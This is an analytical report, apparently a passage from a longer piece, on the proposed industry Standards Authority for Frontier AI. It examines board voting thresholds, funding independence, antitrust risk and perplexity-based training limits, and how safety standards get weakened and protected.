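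Only unnamed sources have described what happened inside the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds, from the same report, that the White House had told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

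Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. That confirmation is the firmest public evidence about the project, and nearly all the more specific details come from anonymous sources.

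On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing those people, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified the report.

The planned body would support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The last task could matter most for unilateral changes by developers, because the Authority might take over interpreting a developer's framework. But a developer that kept control of its framework's text could still rewrite it after a ruling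 it disliked, as Meta can.

The people planning the Authority disagreed about whether it should also test models itself. Some thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that does such tests, lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. Their concern is reasonable, but a private body without guaranteed access could examine only what its members chose to share.

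In early December 2026, the three companies appeared not to have launched the Authority, named its board or published a charter. According to CNA, the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December concern the internal checks that each signatory of its voluntary accord must build. They do not fill the gap left by the stalled order.

### Who would control the text

Hassabis's essay and the reports about the Authority leave most of the important rules open.

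| Question | Hassabis's July proposal | The Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | Not specified | No published rule; the working group has considered candidates for chair |
| Who votes on amendments? | Not specified | No published rule |
| Can a developer leave? | Yes, in the voluntary phase | No published rule |
| What happens if it does? | Nothing at first; later, no US deployment without passing the tests | No published rule |
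| Which public authority stands above it? | The federal government | None, as currently planned |

The only information about appointments is the names the planners have been discussing. Asianet Newsable lists Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, technology advisers in the Trump and Biden administrations, as possible chief executives, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg as possible chairs. Potential scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing office and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

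Several of these people seem unlikely to obey the companies. But the planners would still choose the first leaders of a body meant to bind their employers, and the charter must specify who chooses the next ones. Letting members recruit their successors, as Meta's Oversight Board does, would reduce the founders' influence over time. The Authority would also need a conflict-of-interest rule like ANSI's, under which an adviser with a seat on a developer's foundation board would probably be classed with the developers.

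Voting rules could fail in a less visible way. On a hypothetical board of seven, with one director from each of three founding companies and four independents, the companies would need to persuade one independent to loosen test T if a simple majority could amend it, or two if an amendment needed five votes. But the voting rules protect T only if the companies cannot change them. In Delaware, where many American non-profits incorporate, the default rule is that a non-profit corporation's voting members can amend its by-laws. If the three companies were the only voting members, they could lower the threshold and then loosen T.

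The founders could prevent this by requiring the independent directors' consent to any by-law change. They could also admit groups other than developers as voting members and adopt rules against the kind of packed meeting that voted down plastic conduit in 1980.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid any voting rule is to leave, because no law would stop it from resigning and then releasing its model. A membership contract could make that harder. For example, resignation might take effect only after a year, with the standards still binding on every model the developer had started to train before then. The contract would need a willing enforcer, though, and the other members might not want to sue because they might prefer to keep the same freedom to leave. It would be safer to give the right to enforce the contract to an independent trustee or a public official. OpenAI has already accepted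 something similar in its undertakings to two state attorneys general.

A threat to leave could influence the Authority even if no one left. If the three founders paid equal shares, one resignation would remove a third of the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that no contributor supply more than 20 percent of the budget, which would require at least five contributors. A reserve covering two or three years of costs, paid in advance, would protect the Authority better than a promise of annual fees.

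### Keeping industry money away from the standard

Nine days after Hassabis's essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accepted in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that a body inspired by FINRA could work. They objected mainly to putting every function in one industry-funded organisation. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards institute.

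Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work into three parts with separate structures and funding. One part would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Another would build the shared testing equipment, and the third would carry out the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, but not for the specifications. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning of what happens otherwise.

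If developers did not fund the body, a developer that disliked a strict standard could not threaten to cut the budget of the people who wrote it. But it would be hard to decide which money is neutral. A government grant depends on the next budget, and a foundation's wealth may come from shares in an AI company. A compulsory levy like FASB's would be a compromise. Neither a levy nor outside money would protect the body from pressure in Congress.

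The separation between specifications and equipment may also be incomplete, because developers that pay for the shared testing software could have some influence over the result without changing the specification. For example, a specification could require testers to try hard to draw out capability C, while the software allowed a model only ten attempts at each problem. The people who write the specification would therefore also need to control the number of attempts and the tools.

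Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise two problems that FINRA never faced in overseeing brokers. A body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. It therefore could not publish as much as FINRA does, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it changed a standard because it had learned something or because it was under pressure. The three also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

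### Whether a private body needs a state above it

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers an independent standards board with auditors to an agency under White House control. The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals and the export controls on Anthropic's models, both from June 2026, give that preference some support. A private board could at least keep the text of its standards unchanged after an election.

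The Authority would have much less power to enforce its standards, because no equivalent of the SEC would back it. If an AI auditor reported that a developer had dropped safeguard S, the Authority could publish the finding or perhaps expel the developer, but the model could stay on sale.

Others reject self-regulation for this reason. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI in September and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set the standards instead, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. These standards could "never fall below a level already set". If a threat developed faster than the standards, the government could use an emergency power, which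 a court would promptly review.

That ratchet would block both unilateral weakening and the kind of retreat that FASB made in 2009. It could also make every error in the first edition permanent if "level" refers to the strictness of each clause. If "level" instead refers to the protection that the public receives, the regulator could replace a useless safeguard with a better one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also supports public enforcement. He wants commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become mandatory safety bars enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Some company representatives planning the Authority still hope for a relationship with the US government later, according to Asianet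 Newsable. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may make legislation more likely, though President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

The companies' case for starting without the government rests on expertise and speed. Hassabis argues that a technically focused body with enough industry money to compete for talent could adapt its tests as fast as the field moves. His critics Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy concede part of this, writing that the people able to test frontier models properly have increasingly moved to private companies.

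Both arguments are reasons to give the developers' engineers a large part in drafting, but not to give developers the deciding votes, because a board can take technical advice from people who have no vote. Speed matters mainly when tightening a standard, and a board could still take longer to loosen one.

### A common limit on training

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This was a more specific proposal than a standards body. OpenAI published some of its measurements with the essay, though Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

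A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

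Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

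This has the same form as the invented clause about test T, but it limits training instead of release. It also addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because all developers would stop at the same point under a common limit.

The proposal omits most of the details needed to enforce the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Whoever decided that developers had reached the milestone could end the limit. If the developers made that decision together, they could declare success when the delay became expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,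 endorsed the idea, but the report mentioned no response from other developers.

The choice of unit would matter too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 910 before dividing by N. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,820 would have 0.50 and appear to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference, but the developers would have to agree on that and on a secret text that none of them had trained on.

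In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes a commenter who thinks it works better than counting computing operations, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. An outsider with the right text and access to the model could also recalculate perplexity with little effort, which is an advantage over most tests of danger. Perplexity would miss abilities that a model gains in later training, which may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements too.

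### The charge that it is a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, calls the companies' arrangement a cartel. The charge has some basis in American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output illegal without considering whether they did any good. Courts usually judge product standards more leniently, by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

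A standard can harm competition by keeping rivals out, as in the cases over plastic conduit and boiler cut-offs. If the largest developers required tests that cost $20 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of its revenue per model, while one with $200 million would pay 10 percent. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would help small developers, but the standards body he proposed would set the threshold and could change it.

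The founders might also agree not to compete on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that their joint programme on pollution controls, presented as cooperation for the public good, was really an agreement to delay the equipment. The companies settled without admitting to such an agreement. AI developers that shared a standard could likewise agree to adopt new safeguards no faster than the slowest member.

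An agreement to slow down carries the most legal risk, even if everyone involved sincerely wants to prevent a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that they should take that argument to Congress.

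A rule against releasing a model without a particular safeguard would be easier to defend, because developers could still compete on everything else. An agreement that nobody may train past a certain perplexity looks much more like a limit on output. Developers could reply that each limit would last only until monitoring improved. A court might accept that, but relying on it would be a serious risk.

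Government supervision can protect a body from antitrust liability. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer who did not belong to it. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions, because the SEC had direct authority over the rates and was using it. In 2015 the Court held that a North Carolina licensing board had no immunity when it drove non-dentists out of teeth whitening, even though it was a state agency, because most of its members were practising dentists and the state had not actively supervised it.

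Going ahead without the government therefore makes some of the Authority's most useful powers harder to use. If its members agreed to refuse business to a developer that resigned, they could face the same kind of lawsuit that the stock exchange faced in 1963.

The Authority could lower its antitrust risk by admitting any developer that met published criteria, giving most votes to people with no stake in the market, publishing technical reasons for its decisions and hearing appeals. Those rules would also make it harder for the founders to loosen the standard together. The companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the plan, but even after a favourable reply, private plaintiffs could still sue and the department could change its position. Developers that wanted reliable legal protection for an agreement to slow down would need Congress to authorise it.

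## The cases compared: how standards are weakened and what prevents it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published no rules for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The other eight cases include a wide range of rules they could choose from.

| Case | Who holds the text | Who votes on amendments | Who pays | Who checks compliance | Can the bound party leave? | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
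| Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Anthropic | Its staff, with some outside reviews | Yes, by amending or dropping the policy | Nobody outside the company |
| Meta's content policies | Meta | Meta alone | Meta, through a trust | The Oversight Board, for individual posts | Meta can stop adding money after 2028 | Meta, by rewriting the policy |
| FINRA's rules | FINRA, subject to SEC approval | FINRA's board | Brokers, through fees | FINRA | Only by giving up brokerage | The SEC and Congress |
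| National Electrical Code | The NFPA's Standards Council | Expert panels, then members | The NFPA, largely from sales of publications | Local inspectors | Not where the code is law | State and local governments |
| INPO's nuclear standards | INPO's board | Directors, mostly utility chief executives | Utilities | INPO's staff and visiting peers | Yes, but at the risk of losing insurance | Nobody, though the NRC can close a plant |
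| FAA aircraft standards | The FAA | Nobody; the FAA decides after public comment | The federal budget | The FAA and manufacturers' employees | Not if it wants to sell airliners in the US | Congress |
| EU code of practice | In practice, the Commission | No group has a set vote | The EU budget, for the AI Office | Developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | EU legislators and courts |
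| Ball's licensed bodies | Each private body | Each body decides | Presumably developers | The same private body | Yes, and it can switch bodies | A commission can revoke the body's licence |
| Standards Authority | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule | No law would prevent it | No public authority, as planned |

The law prevents companies from simply opting out of FINRA's rules, an electrical code that a city has adopted, or the FAA's standards. INPO comes closest to binding companies without a law, because of the insurance. None of the nine cases guarantees public-interest groups a vote on the text of the standards, though the abandoned June 2026 draft of California's SB 813 would have given civil society a vote.

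### Weakening the rule

The most direct way to weaken a standard is to amend it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. The remedy is to require someone else's consent, which Meta must obtain before it changes the Oversight Board's charter. But a consent requirement protects only the documents it covers. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments from its main policy to a separate compliance document, and that its published account of the revision never connected the two. A consent rule for an AI standard would therefore have to cover annexes and guidance as well as the main text.

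The letter about boiler cut-offs shows how an interpretation can change a rule's effect without changing its words. ASME responded by having more people review each reply and by publishing the replies. Waivers are easiest to abuse when a developer can grant them to itself, as OpenAI's rival-adjustment clause allows. The FAA's practice of publishing petitions for exemption works better, and Boeing dropped one such petition after a senator objected.

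Delegated checking failed with the 737 MAX, and Congress then required the FAA to validate a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating critical findings. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts, with secure access to non-public information, verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. These auditors would also need last year's text of the standards because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every earlier weakening as the new baseline.

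These routes can substitute for one another. If a body made amendments very hard to pass, its members would have more reason to seek a generous interpretation or an easy test, both of which are harder for outsiders to notice than an amendment. A strict voting rule alone could therefore make a standard look more stable than it is.

### Weakening the body that holds the rule

Nasdaq's dealers gained too much influence over the NASD through appointments, so the NASD had to fill at least half of its board from outside the industry. Reappointment can matter as much as the first appointment. Under the Oversight Board's original 2019 charter, members could serve up to three three-year terms, and trustees appointed by the company oversaw renewals. A member who wants another term has some reason not to annoy the people who can refuse it, and a single longer term would remove that reason.

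A compulsory levy ended FASB's dependence on voluntary contributions. Meta's Oversight Board has no such protection. Quartz (2026) reports that the Board has received more than $280 million from Meta and was discussing its future with the company, including a possible role in AI governance. Even if Meta never mentions money in those talks, the Board is negotiating its future with the company whose decisions it judges.

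Bond issuers could leave strict rating agencies for lenient ones, whereas brokers have no alternative to FINRA. A company can also refuse to join a voluntary body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. If Meta stayed outside the Standards Authority, its releases could trigger the members' rival-adjustment clauses.

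No voting rule or levy protects a standard from a legislature, as FASB learned over stock options and again in 2009. A body's founders can at most make the intervention slow and public, for instance with a minimum comment period fixed in law. Boeing's request to Congress was public, and opponents of the request got two safety conditions in return.

### A voting rule for fifteen seats

Suppose a body has fifteen seats. Developers hold four, independent experts four, public-interest groups three, and governments two. Insurers and deployers (companies that use AI models in their own products) together hold the other two. The developers have 27 percent of the votes, which is below ANSI's usual cap of a third.

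If any change needs eight votes, four developers who agree can weaken the standard by persuading four of the other eleven members, which may not be hard. If deployers filled both seats in the last group and wanted cheaper, less restricted models, the developers would need only two more votes.

Raising the threshold to twelve forces the developers to persuade eight of the eleven other members. But it also lets them veto every improvement, because the others have only eleven votes. If test T became obsolete, the developers could keep it in force by voting no.

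An asymmetric threshold removes that veto. The body could require twelve votes to weaken the standard and eight to strengthen it. The developers would still need votes from eight other members to weaken a clause, but eight of the other eleven members could strengthen it without them.

A simple calculation shows what the higher threshold costs. Suppose all four developers want to relax a clause and each of the other eleven members independently supports them with probability p. If the change needs v votes, the chance that it passes is

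P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = v − 4 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k supporters from eleven people. Let p be 0.3 when the evidence for relaxing the clause is weak and 0.8 when it is strong.

| Votes needed to weaken | Weak case passes | Strong case passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | over 99% |
| 10 | 8% | 99% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 84% |

With these invented probabilities, ten votes looks like a good compromise, but developers can try again. If they brought an equally weak proposal every quarter for two years, and members judged each one afresh, their chance of winning at least once would be 48 percent under the ten-vote rule and about 3 percent under the twelve-vote rule. A body that chose ten could refuse to reconsider a rejected relaxation for a year unless someone produced new evidence.

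The assumption that members decide independently is too optimistic. If several experts depend on grants from developers, or everyone relies on the same developer's briefing, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a weak case will pass more often than calculated. Members can also refuse together. Any four of the fifteen can block a relaxation under the twelve-vote rule, even if capability C turns out to be available in any library.

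One way to reduce that risk is to lower the threshold from twelve to ten when testers with no stake in the result have confirmed the new fact. Six members would then have to object to stop the change. This would reward developers for giving outsiders enough access to check their claims, but it would also give people more reason to fight over the choice of testers.

The body would also need substitutes for absent members, like those on the NFPA's panels. If the thresholds count all fifteen seats, four absences among the other eleven would leave only seven votes for tightening a clause.

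### Deciding what counts as a weakening

When a body requires twelve votes to weaken a standard but only eight to strengthen it, the protection against weakening depends on how the body classifies each amendment. If a simple majority decides the classification, eight members can call a weakening a strengthening and pass it, so the twelve-vote rule would not stop a determined majority.

Some amendments weaken a standard in one respect and strengthen it in another. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.0 changed the effect of a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching the threshold had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but after the change it prompted more evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic argued that the threshold had been set too low to justify the stricter safeguards.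 The same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A supporter could reasonably call the combined changes an improvement, while someone worried mainly about self-copying models could call them a retreat.

Zhu's figures suggest that about 50 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or one in six, were mixed. A standards body could treat all mixed changes as weakenings, as Zhu does, and require twelve votes for any amendment that loosens any part of a standard. That rule would be simple and hard to manipulate, but it would let four members block a mixed amendment that made the public safer overall.

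Splitting the amendment solves the easier cases. Anthropic's two changes did not depend on each other, so a body could have required eight votes for the new threshold and twelve for the relaxed one. A member who would accept the relaxation only in exchange for the new threshold could vote for it on the condition that the new threshold also passed.

A single change is harder to classify when it is unclear whether it makes the standard stricter or weaker. Suppose the old version of T has 100 problems and a pass mark of 60, while the new one has harder problems and a pass mark of 40. Nobody can tell from the wording which is stricter, but the body could run both on ten earlier models. If the old test triggered the clause for four of them and the new test for only three, the change would need twelve votes unless an independent reviewer found that the fourth result had been a false alarm. This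 check would miss differences that appear only in future models, but it would let members argue from results rather than from descriptions of the tests.

Neither the proposer nor the body's majority should settle the cases that calculation can't resolve. A small panel of reviewers with no vote on the amendment could do so, provided it gave written reasons and treated an unresolved case as a weakening. Zhu's study gives some reason to think this would work, because the two additional models' classifications of the direction of each change closely matched Zhu's. But the codebook already specified how to treat mixed changes, so the result is better evidence for writing that rule in advance than for relying on reviewers' unguided judgment.

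### Leaving room for correction

A high threshold is less dangerous if the body has other ways to correct mistakes. The details of a test probably need the most flexibility. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A fifteen-member body with outside members would find such approval even harder.

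American medical-device regulation offers a partial solution. Rost mentions the Food and Drug Administration's "predetermined change control plans" for devices that evolve after approval. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and it does not need a new application for each change the plan covers. An AI body could likewise approve a method for replacing leaked questions in T. Staff could then swap the questions the same week, as long as the method required the replacements to be equally difficult, but lowering the pass mark would still need a vote.

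Loosening a standard should require longer notice than tightening one. Sixty days' notice before a standard is loosened would give outside researchers time to test the developers' claims. The notice period for tightening could be much shorter, though developers need some time to build a safeguard that does not exist yet. If the body required such a safeguard within a week and no developer could meet the deadline, the requirement would amount to a ban on release, and members should have to say so before they vote.

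Some problems need to be fixed in less than a week. Suppose users publish a phrase on 1 March that defeats S. Eight members could act that day to require a replacement for 90 days. But if that requirement lapsed on 30 May, developers who disliked it would only need to wait. The body would therefore have to hold a full vote before then, and the temporary rule would stay in force until it did.

Temporary relaxations, by contrast, need to expire by default. If S turned out to block doctors who were treating poisoned patients, ten members might suspend the faulty part for 30 days. The original text would then return automatically unless a full vote of twelve extended the suspension. Without that limit, a body could keep renewing a 30-day suspension for years.

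The body should also define an emergency before one happens. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to choose the level during a panic. For an AI standard, a confirmed bypass of a safeguard could qualify as an emergency, but a rival's product launch should not, because it creates the commercial pressure that the higher threshold is meant to resist.

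Scheduled review deals with errors that nobody has an incentive to raise. Members might examine the tests every three months and the clauses once a year, using incident reports and audit results. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits would help people learn from real-world outcomes and update standards accordingly. But clauses should not expire automatically if members don't renew them. If renewal needed twelve votes, four developers could end any clause by voting against renewal.

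For each change, the body should publish a redline and a separate list that says whether each material edit strengthens or weakens the standard. Longer explanations are a poor substitute. Among the eight revisions with a published account, Zhu found that accounts listing more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (a moderate rank correlation of −0.58). The link with the account's length was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the finding makes sense, because a long essay on a policy's philosophy can leave out the sentence that changed. The body should also keep every old version online so that auditors and journalists can check the list themselves.

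### Binding a developer to a text it does not control

All these procedures govern how the body changes its own standard. Those changes bind a developer only if a contract, licence or law requires it to follow the standard as amended. Rosenbacke and colleagues rank contracts above voluntary publication and laws above contracts, and note that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks before statutes made it compulsory.

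In a contract, the developer would promise to follow the standard "as amended from time to time". The developer's lawyers would probably object that this binds it to any future change. Limits on what the body may regulate, notice of changes and a right of appeal would make the promise easier to accept and probably easier to enforce. The contract also needs a penalty, because the loss caused by a missing safeguard would be hard to prove. The developer might deposit $100 million with a trustee and lose it after a proven breach.

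Most contracts let a party leave eventually, and even a year's notice would not cover models the developer began training after that year. The contract should also specify whether models already on sale must keep following the standard and, if so, which version. Holding them to the last version the developer accepted would be fair to the developer, but that version would slowly become obsolete.

Customers could make it more expensive for a developer to leave the body. If governments, hospitals and cloud-computing companies bought only models that met the current standard, and wrote that requirement into their contracts, a developer that left would risk losing sales. These buyers might also enforce the requirement more willingly than rival developers would. They would have less leverage over developers whose models anyone can download and run without a contract.

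A licence makes compliance a condition of permission to do something. The body could use its certification mark this way, but losing the mark would matter only if buyers or insurers cared about it. A public licence to release frontier models would be much stronger, because a developer that gave it up could no longer release new models in that country. The authority still could not recall copies already downloaded.

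A law can bind developers without their agreement, as would the duty to respond to updated standards that Piper Alderman lists as part of Australia's plan. In the United States, a law that automatically adopted a private body's future amendments could face the same objections in court as laws that automatically adopt future technical codes.

A developer cannot opt out of a law, but it can avoid it by withdrawing its model from the country or keeping the model just below the legal definition of "frontier". It can also withdraw from the body that writes the standard. If a legislature adopted the Standards Authority's text and the three founders then stopped funding the Authority, the text would remain binding but nobody would update test T. The law should therefore name a public agency to take over the text if the private body closes or stops maintaining it.
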